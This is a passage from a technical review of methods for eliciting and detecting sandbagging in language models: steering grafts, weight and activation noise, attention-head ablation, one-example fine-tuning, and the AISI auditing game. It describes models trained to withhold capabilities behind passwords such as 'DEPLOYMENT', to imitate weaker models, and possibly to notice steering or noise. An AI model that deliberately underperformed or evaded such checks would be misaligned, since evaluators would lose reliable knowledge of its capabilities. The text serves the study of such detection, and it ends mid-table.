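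Tan and colleagues found the same on 15 circuit-broken copies of three larger models. Median recovery from a single-layer graft was between 1% and 5%, and no copy reached 70%. If 70% recovery counts as a detection, their graft detected 28 of the 33 other locks, a sensitivity of 85%. Including the circuit-broken copies lowers the sensitivity to 58% (28 of 48), so the figure depends on which locks the researchers count.

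### When the right letter comes with incoherent text

The graft seemed to do far better on a circuit-broken model released with *The Elicitation Game*. Le and colleagues first used forced-choice scoring, which counts only the answer letter the model rates highest, and found that the graft recovered 89% of the gap. When they let the model write its answer, it still gave the right letter often enough to recover 94% to 99% of the gap.

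But much of the text was incoherent. The grafted model scored 0.45 for coherence, compared with about 1.0 for the model given its password. Counting only coherent answers, recovery was 35%. On the plain password locks from the same benchmark, the graft recovered about 97%, and the text was as coherent as it was with the password.

Le and colleagues conclude that the forced-choice figure overstates what they elicited. It does overstate how much help a user could get from the model. But this higher figure is still informative about whether the model has the knowledge, because an edit that is identical for every question cannot supply the correct answer letters. An evaluator should therefore report both figures and say what each one measures.

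Multiple-choice scoring can also miss locks that take effect while the model writes. Le and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to withhold in free text, where the signal was spread over many generated tokens instead of a single answer token. In three of four copies, they found no graft that both recovered the capability and kept the text fluent. Grafts can work over long outputs, as the success on programs shows, but they do not always.

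### Replaying the password

One intervention opens circuit-broken locks completely, but it needs the password or something like it. As a transformer reads a prompt, each layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, which attention uses when processing later tokens. Tan and colleagues ran the model on the password alone, saved the resulting keys and values, and inserted them while the model answered questions that didn't include the password. This method, which they call a context graft, recovered 100% of the gap on both plain and circuit-broken password locks in all three models they tested.

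They also prove that this must happen, because the keys and values are exactly those the model would have computed if someone had typed the password, so every later step gives the same result. For an evaluator, the context graft is therefore no more powerful than typing the password. It is useful as a positive control because it confirms that the capability survived the circuit breaking and that a failed graft missed a capability that was still there.

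The real password was the word "DEPLOYMENT" and a number between vertical bars. Unexpectedly, replaying a wrong password worked just as well if it kept the bars. Changing the number, or both the word and the number, still recovered about 100%. Without the bars, recovery fell to between 60% and 70%. By the same proof, typing one of these wrong passwords would have unlocked the models.

The training probably explains this. Tan and colleagues showed each model questions with the right password and questions with none, so the model never had to tell one password from another. Greenblatt and colleagues had included wrong passwords in training so that their models would learn the difference. Some locks in this literature therefore also open with wrong passwords, and an evaluator might open them with a lucky guess.

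### Switching off attention heads

Each attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and an evaluator can switch one off by setting its output to zero. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, by Manzi Fabrice Niyigaba and colleagues, uses this to look for withheld capability. The researchers measured which heads' outputs varied together across questions, first when a prompt told the model to answer honestly and then when it said to underperform. They grouped the heads into communities and switched off the heads that lost the most connections to their own community when the model underperformed.

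When models were sandbagging because of a prompt, switching off the selected heads improved every prompting method it was combined with, but by very different amounts. On a test of general knowledge, giving Llama-3.3-70B five worked examples produced an accuracy of 20%, and also switching off the heads raised it to 47%. For Qwen3-32B, writing the start of the model's answer produced 68%, and switching off the heads added only a quarter of a point. The intervention lowered accuracy by at most 1.25 points when models were answering honestly.

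Switching off heads added only 0 to 1.35 points to the prompting methods' scores across four Mistral models with trained locks, which were password-locked or circuit-broken. Niyigaba and colleagues got more from a version that trains a few parameters for each selected head, but this is a small form of fine-tuning and needs correct answers to train on.

The same experiments show that a lock can resist internal edits but fail against a simple prompt. On one of the circuit-broken models, writing the start of the answer for the model gave 61% accuracy, compared with 57% for the trained heads. Circuit breaking is therefore not harder to bypass in general, and evaluators with access to a model's internals should still try simple methods like this.

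### Models built to resist elicitation

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that opening a lock with a more sophisticated method proves little if a few rounds of prompting can also open it. As a harder test, they offer a model that looks for security flaws in code but reports only the kinds that a weaker model would also find. Its written reasoning, which the evaluator does not see, still identifies the withheld flaws about as often as the original model's did.

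Before this training, the model reported 71% of the hard flaws. Afterwards it reported none, whether the researchers asked directly, showed it a solved example or had another model question it for ten rounds. Adding random noise to the weights did not help. Brief fine-tuning on unrelated conversations brought out 3%, and brief training on a weaker model's answers brought out 8%. In the same tests, an ordinary password-locked model reported 39% of the flaws under questioning by the other model and 61% after training on the weaker model's answers.

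Longer fine-tuning partly overcame the resistance. After 512 steps on unrelated conversations, eight times the standard amount, the model reported 40% of the hard flaws. Further training made its output incoherent.

Finke and colleagues did not try steering, and they say that methods with access to the model's internals may still succeed. A reference graft would be difficult here because the model answers honestly about easy flaws and dishonestly about hard ones, so the difference between the two averages would reflect the type of flaw as well as the withholding. Until someone tries steering on a model like this one, we can infer little about such models from the high recoveries on password locks.

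### Models that counteract steering

Steering could also fail because the model recovers from it partway through an answer. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, researchers steered models towards a topic unrelated to the user's question. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and returned to the question while the steering was still active. Smaller Llama and Gemma models rarely did this.

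Most of the experiments on locked models asked for a single-letter answer, so they could not have revealed a model changing course partway through. In a long answer, a sandbagging model might conceivably start to cooperate under steering and then go back to withholding. However, the steering in these experiments pushed the model away from its task, while a graft that restores honest answers pushes it towards the task, and it is unclear whether a model would resist both in the same way.

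Models can also learn to report that someone is steering them. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes fine-tuning seven models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, to detect added vectors. The best result was 95.5% detection for concepts absent from the training, with no false alarms on unsteered runs. But on a test of factual questions, steering affected the models 4 to 25 percentage points more than it had before the training.

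These models needed special training to detect steering, so the result does not mean that ordinary models can do it. Even so, evaluators cannot assume that steering is undetectable. A sandbagging model that recognised steering might take it as a sign of a test and deliberately underperform.

### Knowledge that nobody hid for the experiment

Nearly all of this evidence comes from locks that researchers built to test ways of opening them. Le and colleagues say it remains an open question whether a graft would work on sandbagging that arose naturally. The nearest available substitute is political censorship, because Chinese developers train their models to avoid or distort certain subjects for reasons unrelated to steering research.

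In *Steering the CensorShip* (2025), researchers asked a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 what happened in China on June 4, 1989. The unmodified model skipped its reasoning and refused to answer. When they steered its activations against a direction they associate with suppressed reasoning, it wrote about pro-democracy demonstrations led by students and workers. This one example shows that steering can recover withheld knowledge, but not how much it can recover or how often it works.

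In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) measured how much withheld knowledge they could recover from two Qwen3 models. GPT-5.2 generated 960 questions on 12 subjects, including the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The researchers kept 90 of the 100 questions that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They compiled more than 1,500 relevant facts from the answers of GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. Each Qwen3 model answered every question ten times, and the researchers counted a fact as revealed if the model stated it correctly more often than it contradicted it.

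| Method | Facts revealed by Qwen3-32B | Facts revealed by Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 69% | 27% |
| Steering towards truthfulness | 85% | 40% |
| Removing the refusal direction from the weights | 86% | 43% |
| Sixteen truthful answers to other questions in the prompt | 86% | 50% |
| Continuing a plain-text transcript with an "unbiased AI" | 85% | 61% |
| Fine-tuning on honesty in unrelated conversations | 77% | 73% |
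| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 98% | 98% |

On the larger model, steering worked about as well as the best methods and reduced the share of facts that the model contradicted from 22% to 10%. It did poorly on the smaller model. Fine-tuning without any material on the censored subjects brought out 73% of the facts, so the smaller model must have known roughly that many. That was 47 points more than the model produced without intervention. Steering gained 13 points, or about 28% of that difference. No method removed all the falsehoods.

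Prompting methods did at least as well as steering on both models, and they need no access to the model's internals. For example, putting truthful answers in the prompt raised the share of facts DeepSeek-R1 revealed from 26% to 92%. Part of that method's effect seems to come from just filling the prompt, because putting unrelated conversations there also made the Qwen3 model more honest.

A more favourable test of steering is possible, however. Casademunt and colleagues took their direction from statements a model made when told to be accurate or inaccurate, and added it at one of two depths and one of two strengths. If Le and colleagues' findings on locks carry over, a direction from one kind of dishonesty may have little effect on another. Since Qwen3 sometimes answers the censored questions truthfully, a researcher could compare those answers with the false ones and steer along the difference,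 which would be much closer to the method that worked on password locks.

Those occasional truthful answers also make censorship an easier case than concealed sandbagging. Casademunt and colleagues favored questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully over ones they always refused. Without any intervention, the larger model revealed most of the facts over ten attempts. It was also easy to suspect what the models were hiding and to check their answers against another model. An evaluator looking for a dangerous capability that no other model has would have neither advantage.

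## Random noise as a test for withheld capability

Adding random noise to a model doesn't require honest runs, as reference grafts do, or a guess about which direction matters, as most other steering methods do. The idea comes from *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, which Tice and colleagues published in 2024 and revised in 2025. They reasoned that noise might disrupt whatever makes a model withhold a skill before it disrupts the skill itself. An ordinary model should get worse as the noise increases, but a sandbagging model might improve for a while, so an evaluator who saw a model improve with added noise would have reason to be suspicious.

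The test works only if noise disrupts the withholding more easily than the capability. That is plausible when the withholding comes from a single instruction in the prompt, since the model has to keep following that instruction throughout. It is less obvious when training has built the withholding into the weights.

### How the test works

Tice and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the model's weights:

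W → W + σE

W is a matrix of weights, E is a matrix of the same size filled with random numbers from a bell curve, and σ is the strength of the noise. The evaluator scores the model on multiple-choice questions without noise, then raises σ in steps and scores it again at each one. One draw of E may happen to help and another to hurt, so the evaluator repeats the sweep with several random seeds. Tice and colleagues summarise the outcome as an improvement ratio:

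ξ = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Suppose an ordinary model scores 0.70 without noise and 0.69, 0.61 and 0.30 as the noise increases. Its ratio is 0.69/0.70, or 0.99. If a sandbagging model scores 0.30 without noise and then 0.34, 0.58 and 0.27, its ratio is 0.58/0.30, or 1.93. A ratio of 1.93 is realistic for the easiest kind of sandbagging, since Taylor and colleagues typically found ratios of about 2 in models prompted to underperform.

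Tice and colleagues report that the effect consistently distinguished models they had induced to sandbag from ordinary ones, across various models and datasets. A cut-off tuned on those models could be less accurate on a new model.

Like the recovery percentage, the ratio can mislead when a model starts below chance. If a model deliberately scores 0.10 on four-option questions and noise makes it guess at random, its score rises to about 0.25. That gives a ratio of 2.5, even though random guessing shows no knowledge.

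### Noise on weights and noise on activations

An evaluator can add the noise to the activations instead:

h → h + σε

Here ε is a random vector. Researchers call both versions fuzzing, but they disturb the model differently. One draw of weight noise produces a slightly damaged model that stays the same for every question. When a layer multiplies its input x by the noised weights, the result is

(W + σE)x = Wx + σEx

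The disturbance, σEx, is similar for similar inputs. If a lock produces much the same activations on every question, one draw of E could by chance weaken it on all of them. Activation noise that the evaluator draws afresh at each token lacks this consistency. It may weaken the lock at one token and strengthen it at the next, and over a long answer it has many chances to disrupt the reasoning.

Another difference is that, in that layer, the disturbance from weight noise grows with the norm of the input vector, while activation noise with a fixed σ has the same typical norm whatever it is added to. The evaluator therefore has to scale activation noise to the size of the activations, as with steering vectors.

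Adding noise to activations has had mixed results. Fabien Roger (2025), in *Fuzzing LLMs sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, found it "surprisingly ineffective" on a password-locked model. But Roger suspects that better algorithms could do much more, because Tice and colleagues partly unlocked such models by adding noise to their weights. According to Le and colleagues, Roger's task was mathematics with written reasoning, where one bad step can make the answer wrong.

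A more successful case, raised in the discussion of Roger's post, is *Poser*, by Clymer, Juang and Field (2024). They used pairs of models that gave the same outputs on the available inputs, but only one model in each pair had been fine-tuned to be misaligned. Fuzzing was the best method they tried for identifying the misaligned model. However, this setup includes a benign counterpart for comparison, which someone testing a new model rarely has.

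A model might also notice the noise. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) found that some models could distinguish Gaussian noise from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, often during training. According to the paper, a model might use this ability to tell whether it is in training, but the signal is fairly easy to remove. As with steering, a sandbagging model that recognised the noise could keep underperforming, but no experiment has yet shown a model doing this.

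### How luck inflates the best score

The improvement ratio compares the best of many noised runs with an average or single run without noise. The best of many runs will usually beat the average even if the noise has no effect.

Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.70 at every noise level and the evaluator scores each run on 100 questions. The standard deviation of a run's score is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100) ≈ 0.046

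The highest of 100 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The best of 100 runs will therefore score about 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.046, or 0.815, and the ratio will be about 1.16. The size of this bias depends on the test:

| True accuracy | Questions per run | Runs | Ratio expected from luck alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100 | 10 | 1.10 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 100 | 1.16 |
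| 0.70 | 1,000 | 100 | 1.05 |
| 0.30 | 100 | 100 | 1.38 |

The last row is the biggest problem for the test. A model that is merely bad at the task gets a much higher ratio than a good one, because the same chance gain is divided by a smaller baseline. An evaluator who used the same cut-off for both would tend to flag weak models.

These figures are close to a worst case. Every run uses the same questions, and a lightly noised model gives mostly the same answers each time, so its scores vary less than independent draws would. Strong noise also lowers the model's true accuracy, so fewer runs have a chance of producing the highest score.

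In principle, the evaluator can easily remove this bias by choosing the noise level and seed on half of the questions and calculating the ratio on the other half. Testing a harmless model with similar baseline accuracy over the same number of runs would also show how large a ratio to expect by chance.

### A blinded test of sandbagging detection

The UK AI Security Institute's auditing game, which Taylor and colleagues published in December 2025, tested detection methods under more realistic conditions. A red team built five models, two sandbagging and three benign. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing how many there were or how the red team had made them. The blue team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model it knew to be harmless, but not with the other four.

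To make the sandbaggers hard to identify, the red team trained one of them, Cedar, to imitate the small Llama model's full distribution of output probabilities, so that its mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model hunts for security flaws. Oak's "password" was a two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the description of its tools. The red team also gave two of the benign models odd habits that might look suspicious, and gave Oak one of the same habits so that having one would not suggest a model was benign.

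In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations. In the second, it had 80 more and could train the models. The table shows how likely it thought each model was to be sandbagging:

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger on many tasks | 25%, missed | 96%, caught |
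| Oak | Sandbagger on capture-the-flag only | 93%, caught | 49%, missed |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92%, wrongly flagged | 92%, wrongly flagged |
| Maple | Benign, sometimes changed language mid-reasoning | 91%, wrongly flagged | 49%, cleared |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look large | 95%, wrongly flagged | 95%, wrongly flagged |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. It caught one of the two sandbaggers each time (50% sensitivity). It correctly identified none of the three benign models in the first phase (0% specificity) and one in the second (33%). Calling every model benign would have got three of the five right.

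These percentages come from one game and don't establish how well the methods work in general. One success in two attempts is compatible with a true sensitivity from about 1% to 99%. Taylor and colleagues say they cannot estimate detection rates from so few models and a single blue team. They also think the team exaggerated its confidence, because it had to assign a sandbagger a probability of at least 90% to win.

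The individual mistakes are more informative. Yew was the trusted Llama model with 300 extra layers that passed their input through unchanged, bringing it to 73 billion parameters. The blue team expected a model that size to do better and thought its failures were deliberate. An automated agent reading Baobab's transcripts took its 49.9% accuracy as a sign that it was aiming for a score that wouldn't raise suspicion. The blue team also concluded that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed.

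Probes did point to Cedar in the first phase, but the blue team didn't trust them enough to act on them. The probes also responded to double negatives, which produced false alarms on Baobab. The team based most of its verdicts on prompting, which improved benign models about as much as sandbaggers. Prompting became informative only when Taylor and colleagues later compared each model with the one it was fine-tuned from, and found that sandbaggers generally improved more than their originals. The pairs in *Poser* allowed the same kind of comparison, which the blue team could not make.

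### Noise and feature inspection after the game

The blue team did not use noise during the game. Taylor and colleagues tried it afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so the results do not show that a blinded team would have reached the right verdict.

The researchers added noise to the weights with small random adapters, which change each matrix in only a limited number of directions, instead of changing every weight independently. They checked that this reproduced the original effect on prompted models, then tested Cedar and Oak with and without their passwords. For each task, they divided the best accuracy across all noise levels and seeds by the average accuracy without noise. They did not test the three benign models.

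The mean ratio was 1.094 ± 0.116 on tasks where the models were sandbagging and 1.038 ± 0.076 where they were performing well (p = 0.018). Both are far below the ratio of about 2 in prompted models. Cedar's ratio reached about 1.25 on two of its tasks, but it also rose when Cedar had its password, often by nearly as much.

The paper does not define the ± values, but they are almost certainly standard deviations, which describe how much the ratios varied between tests. They can't be standard errors, because the 0.056 difference between the means would then be too small to give a p-value of 0.018. If the two groups were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.116² + 0.076²), or 0.139. Even if the groups were paired and perfectly correlated, it would be 0.116 − 0.076 = 0.040, which is still too large.

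Standard deviations make it possible to estimate how well the ratio would work as a diagnostic test. Suppose an evaluator flags every ratio above 1.10 and the ratios follow bell curves. About 48% of the sandbagging cases would be above the cut-off, along with 21% of the others. If 5% of 1,000 models were sandbagging, the result would be:

| | Sandbagging | Not sandbagging | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
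| Flagged | 24 | 197 | 221 |
| Not flagged | 26 | 753 | 779 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 24 of the 221 flagged models, or about 11%, would actually be sandbagging. The likelihood ratio is 48/21, so a positive result would multiply the odds of sandbagging by only about 2.3. A negative result would lower the chance of sandbagging from 5% to 3.3%. For half of the positives to be true at this sensitivity, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 21% to about 2.5%.

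The assumption of a bell curve is doubtful. With a mean of 1.038 and a standard deviation of 0.076, it would put 31% of cases below a ratio of 1, but the ratio can hardly fall that low because the maximum includes runs with little noise. A skewed curve that starts at 1, such as a gamma distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, gives a sensitivity of about 32% and a false-positive rate of about 12%. At 5% prevalence, about 13% of positives would then be true, so the conclusion barely changes.

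A more serious problem is that the cases without sandbagging came from the same two models. A benign model with strange habits or a low baseline might respond differently to noise, and evaluators would worry about that kind of model.

To see what the improvement ratio was measuring, Taylor and colleagues compared it with how far each model's accuracy on each task had fallen below that of the original Llama model. The correlation was 0.74, and the trend was much the same with and without the password. They conclude that noise reveals where a model is underperforming but not why. However, I expect part of the correlation comes from how the two quantities are calculated.

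 An unluckily low score without noise increases both the apparent shortfall and the ratio, even if noise has no effect.

Taylor and colleagues also inspected the models' features, but only after the game. They used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the original Llama model, to see which features were most active in Cedar and Oak during evaluations. Some had labels related to programming errors, hedging or refusal, which might have aroused suspicion. But on the same evaluations, the original model's most active feature was labelled as explaining why it could not fulfil an unethical request, although the model refused nothing. A blinded team could easily have mistaken that for sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues did not inspect features in the benign models, so the method's specificity is unknown. They also only observed the features, and suggest that steering or removing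 them could give stronger causal evidence.

### Near-zero recovery on password locks

Le and colleagues compared their reference grafts with noise. In eleven password-locked models, the grafts recovered 94% to 101% of the withheld accuracy, while noise recovered 0% to 3%, hardly better than steering along a random direction.

Random noise does badly against a lock with a threshold because very little of the noise lies along the lock's direction. In a space of 3,584 dimensions, the part of a random vector that lies along any one direction is typically about 1/60 of the vector's length. Activation noise at one layer would therefore need to be about 60 times as long as a well-aimed push to move the lock's coordinate equally far, and half of the random draws would move it the wrong way. Noise that strong would probably destroy the skill before opening the lock. Weight noise isn't aimed at the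 lock either, but its effect is harder to calculate because it acts at many layers.

The noise may also have been too weak to test the idea properly. In the largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, the gap between the honest and locked scores was 0.98, so the locked model got almost every question wrong. If noise had reduced it to guessing among four options, it would have recovered about 23% of the gap. It recovered none, which suggests that the noise barely disturbed the lock or the model's ability to avoid the right answers. The result is good evidence that noise is a poor substitute for a graft at the strengths tested, but weaker evidence that no strength would work.

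These results are hard to reconcile with the partial success that Tice and colleagues had on password-locked models. The studies used different locks and different noise, and either difference could matter. Together with the auditing game, the studies suggest that noise works best on models following an instruction to underperform, which an evaluator can usually find by reading the prompt.

### Removing underperformance and detecting intent

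Fine-tuning was much more effective than noise in the auditing game. The blue team took one transcript in which a stronger model, Claude Opus, solved a problem that the suspect consistently failed. It trained the suspect on that transcript alone for up to 64 passes and kept the version that improved most on the evaluation. By the end of the later analysis, this had restored both sandbaggers to at least their password-unlocked scores on every task they sandbagged.

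It also improved some benign models:

| Model and task | Before | After one example | With the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Cedar, capture-the-flag | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Oak, capture-the-flag | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Baobab (benign), graduate-level science | 0.55 | 0.65 | – |
| Baobab (benign), tic-tac-toe | 0.28 | 0.98 | – |
| Maple (benign), tic-tac-toe | 0.05 | 0.59 | – |

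With a cut-off of 10 percentage points, one-example training would have flagged all four cases in which a model was sandbagging by at least that much. It would also have flagged 3 of the 12 combinations of benign model and task, for a specificity of 75%. A simple explanation for the tic-tac-toe results is that the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by memorising the moves in the example. Baobab's improvement on science questions is harder to dismiss and was one reason the blue team continued to suspect Baobab.

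Even a test that correctly detects withheld capability can overstate how much was withheld. Oak's password raised its score by 13 points, while the training raised it by 36, so most of the gain from training was not capability that the password would have released. Choosing the best of several checkpoints also biases the score upward somewhat, as choosing the best noised run does.

These false positives do no harm if the evaluator wants to know how dangerous a model could be, since the evaluator then only needs to make sure that no model is left underperforming. They matter if the evaluator wants to know whether a model is sandbagging, because that requires separating deliberate underperformance from the ordinary kind. Taylor and Bloom, in a commentary on the game, point out that a password lock has the same structure as benign poor prompting, since in both cases the model performs better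 under some other circumstance. A rise in score after noise, fine-tuning or a graft cannot show whether the underperformance was deliberate.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers look into training models on a few correct demonstrations before testing them for dangerous capabilities. The demonstrations have to come from the task being tested, though. Training Oak on other tasks did not improve its capture-the-flag score, which is why the blue team did not flag it as withholding in the second phase. For open-ended work such as research, perhaps nobody can write a good demonstration. A model that recognised training might also perform well during it and still withhold its capabilities elsewhere.

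Detecting sandbagging is still necessary even if training can remove the underperformance. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways, and that a developer who trained away the underperformance without noticing it would miss this warning sign.

Evidence that a model is underperforming on purpose would have to come from something other than its score, such as written reasoning about underperforming or internal signs that the model represents its answers as deliberately wrong. Cedar and Oak were poor subjects for this search because they had learned to imitate a weaker model and probably had little conception of themselves as sandbagging. The red team had also begun training a model called Willow, first to behave as if instructed to underperform and then to hide the obvious signs. Willow was not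 ready in time for the game, but Taylor and Bloom think it is more likely than Cedar and Oak to represent itself as underperforming on purpose, and they have released it for others to test.

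## When the intervention creates an apparent capability

Steering can raise a locked model's score without revealing a hidden capability. The edit can make the model guess, supply answers that the evaluator put into the edit, or change the output through a route the model does not normally use. Lenient scoring can make any of these gains look larger.

### When guessing counts as recovery

As noted earlier, a locked model that scores below chance can appear to recover some of its capability just by guessing. The share of the gap that guessing alone would close is the chance floor:

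chance floor = (chance accuracy − locked accuracy) / (honest accuracy − locked accuracy)

If a model scores 0.04 on four-choice questions when locked and 0.92 in its honest condition, random guessing, which scores 0.25, would recover (0.25 − 0.04) / (0.92 − 0.04), or 24%, of the gap. That percentage is the floor.

For their eleven password-locked models, Le and colleagues report the accuracy gap but not the two accuracies behind it. Locked accuracy can't be negative, so the floor is at most 0.25 divided by the gap, which gives 26% to 32% for these models. The grafts recovered at least 94%, well above the floor. Removing the direction sometimes recovered much less. It recovered 6% on Qwen2.5-32B (floor at most 26%), 25% on Gemma-2-2B (at most 30%) and 34% on Qwen2.5-1.5B (at most 31%). An evaluator who saw only these three averages could not tell whether the intervention had partly unlocked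 the model or made it start guessing.

Where both accuracies are available, the floor can be calculated exactly. The first three rows below come from Le and colleagues' prompted models, and the last two from Tan and colleagues' tests of Activation Flow, which builds its direction from correct answers:

| Model and lock | Locked | Honest | Steered | Recovery | Chance floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
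| Llama-3-8B, prompt | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 91% | 23% |
| Llama-2-7B, prompt | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 24% | 7% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, prompt | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 43% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned, 4 labels | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.31 | 33% | 26% |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned, 40 labels | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.72 | 79% | 26% |

The 24% gain on Llama-2-7B is better evidence than the 43% gain on TinyLlama, which still scored slightly below chance after the edit. Le and colleagues call the TinyLlama percentage indicative only. The Llama-2-7B result is also weak, because a score of 0.32 on 100 questions is only about 1.6 standard deviations above guessing.

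The 28% recovered by steering along a gradient computed from correct answers is also doubtful. The gradient had some effect, since it beat random directions. But if the locked model scored close to zero, guessing alone would recover at least 25%.

A simple remedy is to measure from chance instead of from the locked score:

recovery above chance = (steered accuracy − chance) / (honest accuracy − chance)

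For Mistral-7B with four labels, this gives 0.06/0.66, or 9%, instead of 33%. The problem rarely arises in programming tests, because random text almost never passes them.

If a model scores far below chance before anyone steers it, that is evidence that it has the knowledge. Someone guessing on 100 four-choice questions has less than one chance in 50 million of getting four or fewer right. Suppose the model recognizes and avoids the right answer on a share k of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is (1 − k)/4, so an accuracy of 0.04 means k = 0.84. If it answered honestly, it would score about 0.88. That figure is probably too high for some models, since a model can avoid the right answer by picking an option that is clearly wrong, which takes less knowledge.

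Tan and colleagues' fine-tuned locks reveal even more of what the model knows. The researchers trained these models to answer with the letter after the correct one, wrapping from D to A. A model that does this reliably has to work out the right answer first, and an evaluator with the answer key could notice the pattern and infer what the model knows from its mistakes. Steering may unlock such a model easily because it only has to undo the last step.

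### Whether the vector carries the answers

A reference graft writes the same number for every question, but a vector that an evaluator has optimised on correct answers might contain some of those answers. A vector of 3,584 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 57,344 bits. The answer to a four-choice question takes two bits, so the vector could in theory hold the answers to more than 28,000 questions. A model could probably use only a small fraction of that capacity, but the size of the vector doesn't rule out memorised answers.

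The labels set a much tighter limit. One label carries two bits, and 40 labels carry 80. With a single label, the best version of Activation Flow raised the average accuracy of a prompt-locked Qwen model on 100 new questions from 0.04 to 0.59. If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, an accuracy of p provides this much information about each answer:

bits per question = 2 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂ ((1 − p)/3)

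For p = 0.59 this is 0.37 bits per question, or about 37 bits for the 100 questions. A two-bit label can't supply that much information, and this label belonged to a different question anyway, so the knowledge must have come from the model.

The calculation assumes that the evaluator did not use the test answers to choose the vector. Picking the best of n vectors by their test scores can leak up to log₂ n bits about the answer key. Trying 80 labelled questions at each of 28 layers gives 2,240 vectors, which can leak up to about 11 bits. That is too little to explain an accuracy of 0.59, but selecting the vector this way still inflates the best score. In this experiment, accuracy ranged from 0.01 to 0.94 depending on which question supplied the label.

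A label can still teach the model a habit, such as preferring one answer letter. Vectors made from a single labeled question gave this preference to a Qwen model locked by fine-tuning, which then scored 0.63 on new questions with the same correct letter and 0.01 on all the others. A label could also teach the expected format, which would raise the score of an honest model that had misunderstood the task.

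Training examples that contain text can leak much more information into the model. A worked solution of several hundred words can carry thousands of bits and may teach a method. In the auditing game, for example, the tic-tac-toe transcript probably taught a benign model a sequence of winning moves.

Using one vector for all questions makes it harder to store individual answers. Tan and colleagues compared a vector fitted to 40 questions at once with the average of 40 vectors, each fitted to one question. On two Qwen locks, the shared vector scored at least 0.93 on new questions, while the average scored at most 0.27.

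The comparison depends on the new questions, because scores on the labelled questions provide almost no evidence of what a model had already learned. The researchers' fine-tuning baseline answered every labelled question correctly in every run, but with ten labels on Mistral-7B's fine-tuned lock it scored only 0.30 on new questions.

Even with held-out questions, an evaluator needs a knowledge-free control, which is a model that lacks the relevant knowledge and goes through the same procedure with the same labels, layers and strengths. Almost all the locked models had the knowledge to begin with, so testing them shows how often steering finds a capability but not how often it appears to find one that isn't there.

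The cleanest control would be a model trained identically to the suspect, except that the developer filtered documents on the dangerous subject out of its training data. Suppose both models start at 0.25, and steering raises the filtered model to 0.35 and the suspect to 0.80 on new questions. About 10 points of the suspect's 55-point gain could then come from the steering procedure itself or from improved general reasoning. An unlearned model would be a poor control because unlearning often suppresses knowledge without removing it. Filtering is more reliable, but training a large model twice is expensive, and usually only the developer can do it.

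An easier control uses the suspect model itself and asks it questions it can't know the answers to, such as questions about events after its training data ended or invented questions with a randomly chosen answer key. The evaluator labels some of the questions, fits the vector to them and tests it on the rest. Accuracy should stay at chance, and a higher score would point to a leak or a pattern in the answer key. Unlike the filtered model, this control doesn't test whether the labels teach useful facts about the dangerous subject.

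TinyLlama is close to an accidental control of this kind. It scored only 0.32 when honest, so it had little knowledge to reveal, and it scored 0.24 after steering. That fits the idea that an edit can't supply missing knowledge. But this is one small model, and Le and colleagues steered it without using answer labels, so the result is not evidence about vectors optimised on correct answers.

### A route the model does not normally use

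An intervention can also produce the expected output without acting on the part of the model that normally produces it. The evidence comes from activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy all or part of an activation from one run into the other. If the output changes to match the other prompt, it is tempting to conclude that the copied part carries the relevant information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain why this can be wrong with a network of three hidden units that outputs whatever number it receives:

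hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third unit carries the number to the output. The first unit also holds the number but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output but dormant, because its value is always zero.

Suppose the network receives 1, so its hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and the researchers patch in the value from a run on 5 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. This adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, the same as if the network had received 5. Yet the third unit, which normally determines the output by itself, hasn't changed. The patch used the difference between the two runs in the disconnected first unit to activate the dormant second unit.

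Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then has John giving something to someone, the model fills in "Mary", and earlier work had traced how. Some attention heads signal the position of the repeated name, and later heads use that signal to choose the other one. Between them is an MLP (the small network that each layer applies at every position), which had seemed to contribute very little. The researchers trained directions to carry the position signal, in both the MLP and the residual stream, and patched between prompts with the names in opposite orders:

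| What they copied from the other prompt | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
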